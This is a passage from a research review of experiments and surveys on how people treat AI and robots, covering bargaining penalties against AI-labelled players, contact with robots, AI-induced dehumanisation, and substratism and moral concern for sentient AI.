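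| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the player was in the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| Average pay when in the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 | £0.123 |
| Average pay per round (the first row times the second) | £0.878 | £0.729 | about £0.150 |

The cost of exclusion is the difference in inclusion times the average of the two pay levels, 0.047 × £0.935, or about £0.044. The cost of worse terms is the difference in pay times the average inclusion rate, £0.123 × 0.859, or about £0.106. Worse terms therefore account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%, so a regulator who checked only whether AI agents were getting deals would miss most of their disadvantage. By contrast, an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, by Baranski and colleagues, found that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out.

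Even in deals that all three players accepted, players labelled human earned about £0.117 more. Accepting a bad offer can be sensible in this game, since a player who refuses may get nothing while the other two make a deal.

The 18% figure is a comparison between players who were dividing the same pot, so it includes both what one side lost and what the other gained. Players in groups where everyone had a human label earned an average of £0.805. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 10% less than that, and players labelled human earned about 9% more. A single AI-labelled player grouped with two human-labelled players earned 18% less than players in all-human groups, but when two of the three players had the AI label, they earned only 6% less.

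The opening offers show where the money went. These are the average first proposals of players who themselves had a human label:

| Opponents | Proposer keeps | Offer to a human | Offer to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 5.96 | 3.02 each | – |
| One human and one AI | 6.28 | 3.33 | 2.39 |
| Two AIs | 7.00 | – | 2.50 each |

The first two rows show that when an AI replaced one of the two human opponents, proposers offered it 0.63 points less. They kept about half of this difference and offered the other half to the remaining human. Proposers who were themselves labelled as AI without knowing it kept almost three quarters. So selfishness explains a large part of the lower offers, but people also moved points from the AI to the other human, which brought them no direct gain. They may have done this because they favoured humans, or because they thought it would be easier to close a deal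 with one.

The penalty did not clearly fade over the ten rounds, even though participants saw the supposed AIs behave exactly like people. The premium for human opponents was 0.86 points among proposers under 30 and 0.47 among those aged 50 or over, so greater familiarity with the technology doesn't obviously reduce the penalty.

Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether it matters whom an AI works for. They told some groups that the AI players were independent agents, and others that a human might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates, so a person who sends an AI to negotiate seems to face a penalty too. However, the data are compatible with delegation reducing the gap by about half or increasing it by almost as much, and the researchers' test narrowly failed to show that the two gaps were equivalent. After the game,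 participants leaned toward agreeing that they would let an AI negotiate for them in future (an average of 4.11 on a six-point scale), though presumably few had considered that their own AI might be treated the same way.

About 9% of participants said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI, which probably reduced the measured penalty slightly. All the participants were Americans recruited online. The same experiment might well produce a smaller gap in Japan, given what Karpus and colleagues found there.

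### Games in which the label made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no penalty. Their 236 participants played in groups of four, each with three people and a bot that the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player, including the contributor.

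Participants contributed 0.4 fewer tokens on average when the bot was labeled an AI. Mutzner and colleagues ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction, and they conclude that people follow the same norms of cooperation in groups that include an AI. They call the equivalence "bounded" because participants saw only the group's total contribution, not each member's.

Some of the bots contributed everything in every round and others contributed nothing, yet this made no detectable difference to what people did. If participants barely reacted to how much the fourth player contributed, they were unlikely to react to its label. The game also gave them no way to single out the AI, because giving it less would have meant giving the two other humans less as well.

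Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people treat an AI better when the group includes other humans, citing an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Godazgar and colleagues found the opposite, that the penalty against AI was almost twice as large when humans were in the majority. The rules of the games may explain the difference. In the game with a shared account, having more humans in the group gives a player more reason to contribute, which benefits the AI along with everyone else. In the bargaining game, each additional human is another possible partner for a deal that gives the AI less.

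Conversation may also increase cooperation with AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 234 people, in which most conditions paired participants with GPT-5.2 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Without communication, participants cooperated 49% of the time. When they could chat with the AI before the first round, this rose to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. With chat in every round, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human.

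However, the experiment had no condition in which people played with a human without chatting, so it can't show whether conversation removed a penalty or there was none to begin with. GPT-5.2 also made its own choices and wrote its own messages. If it was a better partner than the average person, participants could have cooperated with it just as much despite some bias against its label.

### What the penalty measures

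People could give an AI less than they give a human because they expect it to play differently, because they think it feels nothing, or because they favour humans as a group. Different expectations can't fully explain the gap, since it is large even when people don't have to predict their partner's move, as in dictator games and for second players in the trust game.

Expectations about how AIs bargain could still explain much of the penalty in bargaining. A proposer who offers an AI two points because she thinks AIs settle for little is engaging in statistical discrimination. The instructions gave her no good reason to think so, since they described the AI as trained on human play, but Godazgar and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected. Experience might not correct her. An AI that gets a low offer from two opponents has to take it or risk getting nothing, and taking it confirms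 her belief that AIs settle for little. Researchers could test this explanation by asking each proposer for the lowest offer they think the other player will accept, then comparing how they treat humans and AIs they expect to accept the same amount.

Low mind attribution, the tendency to see AIs as having little capacity to think or feel, fits more of the evidence. It would explain why the gap between how people treat humans and AIs is largest for simple generosity and almost absent for trust, since people can rely on something without caring about its welfare. It would also explain why Americans feel so little guilt. Researchers could test this explanation by letting a human keep the AI's winnings, because then believing that the AI has no feelings is no reason to give it less. If low mind attribution were the only cause, the gap should shrink considerably.

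In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the gap between how people treated AI and human opponents didn't detectably shrink when participants were told that the AI was acting for a human. This is fairly weak evidence against low mind attribution as a complete explanation of the gap. Participants saw the word "AI" throughout the game but read about the delegation only before it started. The check at the end asked which labels their opponents had, not whom the AI was working for, so some may have forgotten. Godazgar and colleagues cite other studies in which people bargained more generously once they understood that a human would benefit from an AI's earnings, and some in which people were less fair or less trusting when an AI decided on someone's behalf. *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, examined the problems of delegating decisions to automated agents years earlier,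 but the effect of delegation is still unclear.

Group bias is the hardest of the three to isolate, partly because its proponents tie it to mind attribution. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch argue that people put computers in the out-group because they see less of a mind in them. On that account, evidence for low mind attribution is also evidence for group bias, and no experiment could favour one over the other. The two can be separated only if group bias is taken to include something more, such as a preference for humans that remains when neither partner can benefit. An experimenter could test for this by telling people in a dictator game that the other player, whether human or computer, cannot keep anything they are given. If someone still gave more to the human, the reason would have to be something other than who enjoys the money.

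Current evidence suggests that people in two-player games keep more for themselves when their partner is an AI mostly because they feel less obligation to machines, so taking from one doesn't feel wrong. The bargaining experiment also provides slight evidence of real favouritism toward humans, since proposers gave some of the AI's points to the other human, but they could have done this for strategic reasons.

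### Why dividing other people's money shows no penalty

Zhuang and colleagues' participants rewarded agreement from humans and AI about equally, which is puzzling if people treat AI partners worse in these games. The study's measure could have missed lower overall generosity toward AI, but two features of the method would probably have kept the penalty small anyway.

The participants were handing out the experimenters' money and couldn't keep any of it, so they had no reason to be selfish. Karpus and colleagues' results suggest that this removes most of the motive for exploiting an AI, because people cooperated less with an AI mainly when they profited from doing so.

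Each participant also dealt with only one kind of partner, so nobody had to choose between a human and an AI. Dealing with both seems to widen the gap. In the bargaining game, offers to humans and AIs differed by about 0.80 points when each proposer faced one of each, but by 0.49 points when some proposers faced two humans and others faced two AIs. In the dictator games of de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, the gap was 17 percentage points when the same people played with both a human and a computer, and 5 points when each person played with only one. However, those two experiments also recruited different kinds of people, and only the second varied the faces.

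Tajfel's original matrices often made people choose between the groups. A version that paired a human with an AI would remove self-interest from the decision but still make people choose between the two. If both payments went to real people, with the AI's share going to its owner, and participants still gave the human more, neither greed nor the AI's lack of feelings could easily explain it.

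## Experiments that change how separate people and machines seem

People brought their existing views of machines to the games with AI partners. Other researchers have tried to change those views by letting people get to know a robot, reminding them that robots are taking over human jobs, or making a machine seem more human. Some also tested whether people then treat each other differently.

### Contact between human groups

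The best-known way to reduce prejudice is to bring members of different groups together. Gordon Allport proposed this in 1954, and Thomas Pettigrew later restated the conditions under which it should work. The groups should meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities or custom.

In 2006, Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) explains that contact seemed to help even without the four conditions. It also seemed to improve attitudes toward the whole out-group as much as toward the members people had met. But few of the studies assigned people to contact at random, and people who already like a group are more likely to spend time with it.

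*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, by Paluck, Green and Green, included only the 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. The average effect was still 0.39, but less precise studies reported larger effects, which often means that disappointing results went unpublished. The three studies with an analysis plan written in advance had an average effect close to zero.

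A later version of Lowe's review (2025) combined 41 preregistered experiments, counted only the outcomes researchers had named in advance as their main ones, and found an effect of about 0.1. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) also included unregistered experiments, and found an effect of 0.29 from 61 papers but 0.15 from the registered ones alone. If the true effect is 0.1, a randomly chosen person who had contact would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time. If the effect is 0.43, the figure would be 62%.

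So contact probably helps, but less than psychologists long believed. It may also do more for the group members people meet than for the rest of the group. An earlier version of Lowe's paper describes an experiment in which Mousa put Iraqi Christians on football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Six months after the programme ended, players from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but Mousa detected no change in whether they went to a mixed social event or gave money to a mixed charity. Clochard, however, also finds improvements toward whole groups.

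Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues found in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* that bad encounters with another group have stronger effects than good ones, especially when people can avoid that group and want to. Customers can often ask for a human instead of a chatbot, so someone whose first chatbot was useless may never try a better one.

### Contact with robots

*The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* predicts that contact will change attitudes toward robots much as it changes attitudes toward minorities people rarely meet. Researchers have generally reported better attitudes after people looked at a robot, touched one or imagined meeting one.

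Researchers in Istanbul had people hold a real conversation with Doğa, a humanoid robot. The person and the robot took turns asking each other five questions, and the robot's questions were designed to get people to reveal more and more about themselves. A hidden experimenter operated the robot, which gave scripted answers. Similar procedures have improved relations between ethnic groups.

In the first experiment, 103 students took part, and those who talked to Doğa felt warmer toward social robots than those who never met it. Just seeing a robot might have had the same effect, so the second experiment, with 148 members of the public, added a group who spent a few minutes in the room with Doğa without interacting. Warmth toward social robots did not differ significantly between the three groups, but people who had talked to Doğa trusted robots more and felt more sympathy for them than people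 in either other group.

The conversation did not detectably increase warmth in either experiment toward a category that combined industrial robots with robots in general, or toward human groups such as refugees. The researchers report indirect effects, because people with more sympathy for robots also felt warmer toward some of these groups, but that could mean only that some people are warm toward everyone.

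The students who talked to Doğa attributed more mind to robots, but this did not explain why they felt warmer toward robots. Trust and sympathy explained the warmth better. Contact might therefore improve how people treat machines without changing what they believe about machines' minds, although both experiments measured only feelings and opinions, not behavior.

### Robots as common outsiders

A robot can also make other people seem more alike. A Christian and a Muslim may seem very different, but less so when compared with a robot. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, start from the idea that people treat outsiders better when they see them as part of a larger shared group. Jackson and colleagues predicted that thinking about robot workers would increase what they call "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other humans,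 and so reduce prejudice.

Realistic group conflict theory predicts the opposite. If robots take jobs, people have to compete harder for those that remain, and may turn against immigrants and minorities.

Jackson and colleagues ran six studies with more than 3,000 people. In the first, a survey of 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about human out-groups (r = −0.18). This is weak evidence because of an adjustment the researchers made before running their regressions. They subtracted each person's average answer from that person's answers, to correct for people who rate everything highly. This tends to create negative correlations, because anyone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

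The other five studies were experiments. In one, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking more and more human jobs or that robots were just a fad. Given a list of four out-groups, those who read about robots taking jobs rejected an average of 0.38 groups as neighbours, while the others rejected 0.59. The difference was barely statistically significant. The study also had no neutral article, so the fad article may have increased prejudice, rather than the jobs article reducing it.

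In another experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about having immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation in roles such as their doctor, their manager or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in the same roles, and this half rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. But people who have just imagined a robot marrying their child may rate any human higher by comparison, without feeling closer to that human.

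An experiment about money is harder to explain this way. Its 729 participants divided $3,000 in bonuses among workers in an imaginary future community. When all the workers were human, Black workers got an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When about a quarter were robots, the gap was $1.29, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, but not significantly. The money was imaginary, and even the larger gap was less than 5% of an equal share, which was $100.

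The last two experiments tested whether panhumanism explains the effect, with mixed results:

- 583 people wrote about the robot workforce, a time they had felt anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve human groups according to whether they belonged with themselves. Those who had written about robots included one more group on average, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But writing about robots had no overall effect on any of the three measures of prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect chance, or that the sorting task distracted people.
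- 607 people read either a passage about robots or neutral instructions. The passage made them feel closer to humanity and raised their ratings of out-groups by about 5 points out of 100, with no detectable difference between white, Black and Hispanic participants. However, it also asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer.

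Across the studies, the average reduction in prejudice was 0.26 standard deviations. But Jackson and colleagues also collected data from 37 nations, and found that prejudice had increased more in those that had automated faster over the previous 42 years. Rising unemployment explained part of the difference. The researchers suggest that people feel closer to each other when they see robots as a distinct group, but not when automation takes forms such as self-checkout tills. In that case, people may not realise why jobs are disappearing and may blame immigrants.

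That might be right, but the experiments measured reactions to a brief reminder, while the national data cover decades in which people actually lost jobs. Countries differ in many other ways, so the national data can't show that automation caused the prejudice. Still, they are a good reason not to expect automation to make people more tolerant overall.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiments. The closest follow-up is *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, which links using AI more often with identifying more strongly with humans in general, but this is only a correlation. The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues also fits the earlier results, because proposers offered a human opponent more when the other opponent was an AI. But the proposers may have just wanted to close a deal.

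Even if people start to see others as part of their own group, they may not behave differently. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), a chatbot talked with 658 white Americans and, in some conversations, presented Latino immigrants as fellow Americans. Those conversations made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, but had no significant direct effect on participants' behavior.

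These experiments provide little evidence about how people would treat the robots. Jackson and colleagues compared the bonuses of human workers with each other, so their results don't show whether participants took money from the robots to close the racial gap. People could feel closer to other humans without becoming hostile to machines, just as the East African groups in Brewer's data thought highly of themselves without keeping more distance from outsiders.

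### Human likeness as a threat

If people leave machines out of their group because machines seem so different, making a machine more human-like should make people more willing to include it. But people also want their own group to be distinct, so a machine that is too human-like might cause identity threat, the feeling that this distinctness is at risk.

In 2016, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten showed participants pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots and androids, which look almost exactly like people. Participants worried most about androids harming humans and least about mechanical robots doing so. In a second study, participants also thought that androids blurred the line between humans and machines the most, which helped to explain their worry.

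Robots' behaviour can also make them seem threatening. In 2017, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people a video of robots that supposedly could or could not act autonomously. People who saw the autonomous robots thought robots were a greater threat to jobs, safety and human uniqueness, and opposed robotics research more strongly. Grundke et al. (2024) describe evidence that machines often seem eerie when they appear to have human-like mental abilities, an effect known as the "uncanny valley of mind".

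In team games, by contrast, *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* found that a robot's human likeness did not change the strength of group bias, and *Our Robots, Our Team* found group effects with both humanlike and machinelike robots. Those games used robots that nobody would mistake for a person, so they don't show how people would treat an android teammate. Ferrari and colleagues asked people what they thought of androids, not how they would treat one. People could worry about a robot as an example of where technology is heading and still treat it fairly as a teammate.

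### Emotional AI and the treatment of human workers

Human-like machines may also change how people see other humans. When people think of a typical example before judging a category, their judgement tends to move toward the example. Someone who has just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusts politicians less. An extreme example moves people's judgement away from it, because they use it as a contrast.

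Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, apply this to AI. If a machine seems to have feelings, people may take it into account when they judge what humans are like. But they still think it has less of a mind than a person, so including it lowers their view of humans. Kim and McGill call this "assimilation-induced dehumanization".

In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour, then read the same description of it. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it. They were also more willing to support harsh working conditions for people, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group.

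A second experiment, with 451 people, added an extreme version of the robot, which could also see X-rays and infrared light. The table shows how strongly participants dehumanised people in general, also on a scale from 1 to 7:

| The robot's abilities | After seeing it dance | After seeing it do parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Far beyond human | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Dancing by a robot made people seem less human when the robot's abilities were ordinary, but more human when its abilities were far beyond a person's. This reversal supports the theory, and the idea that impressive robots make humans look inferior does not easily explain it.

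The effect also seems to depend more on the AI's emotional skill than on its intelligence. In a third experiment, an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions led to more dehumanisation (3.12) than an AI that made medical diagnoses (2.92). The diagnostic AI had no detectable effect compared with a simple survey program.

Two further experiments involved choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read that AI was either very good or still poor at understanding emotions, then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses. They then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card for a chance to win. Amazon was chosen by 65% of those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotions and 52% of the others. In the other experiment, 331 people read about a customer service assistant. Of those told it could respond to customers' emotions, 37% donated a 25-cent bonus to a mental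 health fund for human service staff, compared with 50% of those told it only summarised customers' information.

In both of these experiments, people who had read about emotional AI also rated humans as slightly less human. But other explanations are possible. An enthusiastic article about AI might make a technology company like Amazon more appealing. People might also think service staff need less support if an AI can deal with upset customers. Kim and McGill preregistered their studies, but several important results only just reached statistical significance, so an independent replication would be valuable.

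If the effect is real, it fits Rai and colleagues' finding that seeing less mind in people makes it easier to harm them for gain. It would also mean that seeing more mind in a machine doesn't guarantee better treatment for anyone. Participants who read about emotional AI placed AI closer to a mature human (41 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27), but Kim and McGill did not test whether they would have treated it better.

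These results seem to conflict with Jackson and colleagues' finding that robots bring people together. The contrast effect could reconcile them, since robots that people see as clearly different should make humans seem more alike and more human. But one of Jackson and colleagues' experiments described robots that might marry people and run for office, and such robots are not very different from humans. Neither team measured both closeness to humanity and how much mind people see in others, and people could feel closer to other humans while thinking less about what warehouse workers feel.

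Kim and McGill also caution that they avoided androids, robots that look almost exactly like people. Such robots might threaten people's sense of being special, and so motivate them to see *more* humanity in one another. People might therefore treat human workers worse as machines become more human-like, and then better again once the likeness becomes threatening.

### What lasts beyond one session

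Most of the evidence on how long such changes last comes from contact between humans. *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?* combined 25 comparisons made at least a month after contact programmes ended, and found that attitudes were still better. But some effects fade. In a Norwegian military experiment described in Lowe's earlier version, men who shared rooms with women during an eight-week boot camp had more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but not six months later.

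Equal status may matter more for how long the effect of contact lasts than for whether it appears. In another experiment that Lowe describes, Greene and colleagues had Mexicans work for ten minutes with a supporter of a rival party. Participants became more tolerant whether or not the two had equal status, but the improvement lasted only when they did. People usually give AI assistants orders, so if status has the same effect in contact with machines, everyday use may do little to improve attitudes in the long run.

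The experiments with machines by Jackson and colleagues, Kim and McGill, and the researchers in Istanbul all measured effects in the same session. Kim and McGill say only that brief exposure changes attitudes and behaviour "at least transiently". Someone who talks to a sympathetic chatbot every day gets far more exposure than their participants did. This could strengthen the effect or teach the user how the chatbot differs from a person. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use an emotional or a plain chatbot for several months, then measuring how they treat machines and human workers some weeks after they stop.

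## Surveys of prejudice and moral concern toward AI

The experiments with Doğa, articles about robot workers and dancing robots all measured attitudes just after researchers had tried to change them. Surveys measure what people already think, usually with larger samples. Researchers can also use them to ask about machines that may not exist yet, such as an AI that feels pain. This is useful because the simplest reason for treating a machine worse than a person is the belief that it feels nothing.

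### What Americans say

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including many AI systems. They thought the AI systems had little ability to feel, and on average they considered ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They placed the systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants.

Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. It is the longest-running source on attitudes toward AI that could feel. The survey covers nationally representative samples of American adults and their views on both existing AI and "sentient" AI, defined as AI that can have good and bad experiences. Support is lower for greater commitments. In the first wave, 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.3% would include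 them in the moral circle. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023 and found 38% support for legal rights.

The newest wave with published results covered 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Asked whether sentient AI already exists, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure.

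Other answers have changed less, even though ChatGPT appeared between the first two waves. Sentience Institute compared 93 answers from 2021 and 2023 and found significant changes in nine. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in existing systems and expressed more concern for some kinds of AI. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes the overall rise in moral concern as significant, but it can't have been dramatic if so few answers changed.

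### Legal protection for AI that can feel

If people treat machines worse only because they think machines feel nothing, they should treat a machine that can feel much as they treat other feeling beings. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that comes close to testing this. In it, 1,061 American adults rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects the welfare of nine groups and how much it should. One group was sentient AI, which participants were to assume exists and can feel pleasure and pain. They also answered whether each group includes at least some "persons" and whether it should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases.

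| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People in the far future | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Participants wanted 23 points less protection for sentient AI than for animals, although both can feel. Some may have been unable to take the idea of a feeling machine seriously, and so answered as if the AI felt nothing. But feeling was clearly not their only criterion, since the environment got 85 points even though parts of it, such as rivers, feel nothing. Corporations came last, presumably because participants thought they already had too much protection. Participants may have wanted to protect whatever seemed valuable and defenceless,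 and a sentient AI might seem able to look after itself.

Sentient AI ranked low, but participants still wanted it to have about twice the protection they thought it had.

Legal scholars gave similar answers on lawsuits. In an earlier survey of 500 law professors from around the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for allowing sentient AI to sue. The professors also favoured protecting it less than animals or the environment. But in another survey, of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, about 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons, compared with 33% of the public for sentient AI. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* suggests that lawyers and laypeople understand the word "person" differently. This is plausible because the professors and the public also gave very different answers about the other groups.

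### The substratism scale

People might want less protection for a sentient machine because of what it is made of, an attitude called substratism. The paper *Substratism* presents a scale for measuring this attitude, based on five preregistered studies with 2,129 people in total.

In the first study, the researchers started with a large pool of statements, looked at which answers tended to go together, and kept eight statements. The answers reflected a single underlying attitude. The second and third studies confirmed this single attitude with new participants and compared their scores with other attitudes. Substratism was related to how threatened people felt by AI and how much they interacted with it.

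In the last two studies, the scores predicted who would put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donation decisions. They also predicted who would choose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) used an older six-item version of the scale in a survey, including the statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". The statement doesn't specify whether the artificial beings can feel, so someone could agree with it because she would discount a machine's pain, or because she doesn't think anything made of silicon could be in pain.

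*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggests that the second reason matters a great deal. In six experiments, people treated robots differently from humans even when the robots were perfectly human-like. They thought the robots lacked consciousness and a soul. They accepted a biological organism's claim to be conscious but not the same claim from a silicon robot.

This resembles statistical discrimination. People judge an individual machine by what they believe about machines in general, even when it behaves exactly like a person. The belief has some basis, since every being that people generally agree is conscious is biological. Researchers could show that substratism is more than a belief about minds only if substratism scores predicted choices even among people who accept that the AI in question can feel.

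*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) made a similar check for animals. It found that people value some species less than others, and that beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience don't fully explain the difference.

### Why substratism doesn't look like ordinary prejudice

People who are prejudiced against one group are often prejudiced against others. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which a single general tendency accounted for 50 to 60% of the variation in different prejudices. If bias against AI were ordinary prejudice with a new target, people who look down on women or ethnic minorities would also tend to look down on AI.

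Speciesism, giving animals less moral weight because of their species, fits this pattern fairly well. Caviola and colleagues gave 242 Americans a six-item speciesism scale and standard measures of other prejudices. They also measured social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others.

| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism | After accounting for social dominance orientation |
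|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Social dominance orientation correlated with speciesism at 0.42. Once the researchers accounted for it, the link between speciesism and racism disappeared. People who like hierarchies seem to apply them to both human groups and animals.

People don't seem to apply their other prejudices to machines in the same way. *Substratism* reports that scores on the new scale have weak or no correlations with other prejudices and the attitudes that underlie them. In the earlier survey by Pauketat and Anthis, the correlation between substratism and social dominance orientation was 0.16. Two measures with that correlation share about 3% of their variation, compared with about 18% for a correlation of 0.42, so how much someone likes hierarchy is a poor predictor of how they regard AI.

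Wording is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two older scales share a nearly identical statement, with "animals" in one and "artificial beings" in the other. The sample might explain some of it. Pauketat and Anthis's participants averaged only 2.26 out of 7 on social dominance orientation, and a correlation is harder to detect when nearly everyone scores low. But the newer studies, with different participants, found results in the same direction.

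This is good evidence against one version of the group-bias explanation, in which the same people who mistreat minorities will mistreat AI, and for the same reasons. A campaign that reduced racism would probably do little to improve how people treat AI.

But people could still be biased in favour of humans as a group. In line with Jackson and colleagues' idea of panhumanism, someone who feels close to all of humanity may be less racist than average and also more inclined to put humans before machines. People who dislike anyone unfamiliar would be both more racist and more biased against machines. If the population contains both sorts of people, the two patterns could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between racism and bias against machines. Measuring identification with humanity alongside substratism would help to tell whether this happens.

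The result also applies only to bias against machines in general. In the study by Eyssel's team, White Americans' prejudice against Black people did predict how they rated a darker robot, because they were applying a racial division between humans to a machine.

### Who gives AI moral consideration

Pauketat and Anthis looked for other traits that predict how much moral consideration people give to AI. They analysed answers from 283 Americans, who rated "robots/AI" as a group. One outcome was moral exclusion, or refusing to apply ideas such as fairness to artificial beings. The table shows how strongly some of the predictors were related to moral exclusion, as standardised regression coefficients. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the predictor excluded AI more.

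| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Substratism | 0.48 |
| Techno-animism (seeing something like life or spirit in technology) | −0.38 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | −0.36 |
| Positive emotions toward AI | −0.29 |
| Realistic threat | 0.06 |
| Identity threat | 0.01 |
| Negative emotions toward AI | −0.05 |

The first result is partly circular, because anyone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans is likely to deny that fairness applies to them. People higher in substratism also expected future AIs to have less of a mind (a coefficient of −0.30), which again makes substratism hard to separate from beliefs about what machines can feel.

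The results on emotions are more informative. People who felt warmly toward AI excluded it less from moral consideration, but those who felt emotions such as disgust, anger or fear did not exclude it detectably more. This resembles the pattern Greenwald and Pettigrew described between human groups, where bias appeared in positive ratings rather than negative ones. AI may receive little moral consideration mainly because few people feel any warmth toward it. But the survey can't establish which causes which, and people may feel warmly toward AI because they already think it matters.

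### Threat and moral concern

Many Americans see AI as a threat. In March, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that advances in AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, a realistic threat. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human, which is closer to an identity threat. Far fewer people worry that AI systems might suffer. When the website Clearer Thinking asked about 16 possible concerns, AI suffering came last by a clear margin.

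So far, surveys provide little sign that people who feel threatened by AI have less moral concern for it. Such a link would be natural to expect, since people who feel threatened by a human out-group tend to have more negative attitudes toward it.

Perceived threat and moral concern both rose between 2021 and 2023. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. These people felt less threatened than the national sample (an average of 4.47 compared with 4.72) and also had less moral concern for AI (2.51 compared with 2.94, on a separate measure). However, the national sample scored higher on nearly everything, including support for caution about sentient AI and for activism on its behalf, so some of its members may just have been more inclined to agree with whatever they read.

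Pauketat and Anthis found another hint in their questions about protecting people from robots, such as whether participants would sign a petition against harmful robot behaviour. They expected supporters of AI rights to say no, but people who would campaign for AI rights were also more willing to sign. The researchers dropped these questions and suspected that participants were confused. But someone can consistently believe that AI could be dangerous and could also be wronged.

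Believing that AI has a capable mind could make people both feel more threatened by it and care more about it. That could hide a real trade-off, in which people who feel more threatened care less than others who see equal mind in AI. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, the threat measures added almost nothing to the prediction of moral exclusion, but this doesn't rule out a trade-off. The questions about identity threat did not measure one thing consistently. The analysis also included threat and substratism at the same step, so if feeling threatened makes people more substratist, some of the effect of threat would have shown up as an effect of substratism.

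Ratings also let respondents avoid choosing between human safety and AI welfare, since they can rate both highly. A ban on sentient AI appeals to people worried about either. A trade-off is more likely to appear when helping an AI would leave a human worse off, as in the moral dilemmas in *Substratism*.

### How well answers predict behaviour

The best evidence that these attitudes matter comes from those dilemmas and donation decisions, but both closely resemble the questions on the scale. Someone who has just agreed that humans matter more than AI will probably choose the human when asked to choose between them. It is harder to predict how people will act when nobody has raised the question of moral worth.

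Pauketat and Anthis gave participants a $2 bonus and let them donate any part of it to organisations that reduce nonhuman suffering. On average, they gave 29 cents. People who morally excluded AI gave slightly less (r = −0.15), but donations were unrelated to how much mind people saw in current AI (r = −0.03). This was a poor test of concern for machines, because most donors chose Mercy For Animals or the World Wildlife Fund. The best predictor of donating was avoiding animal products.

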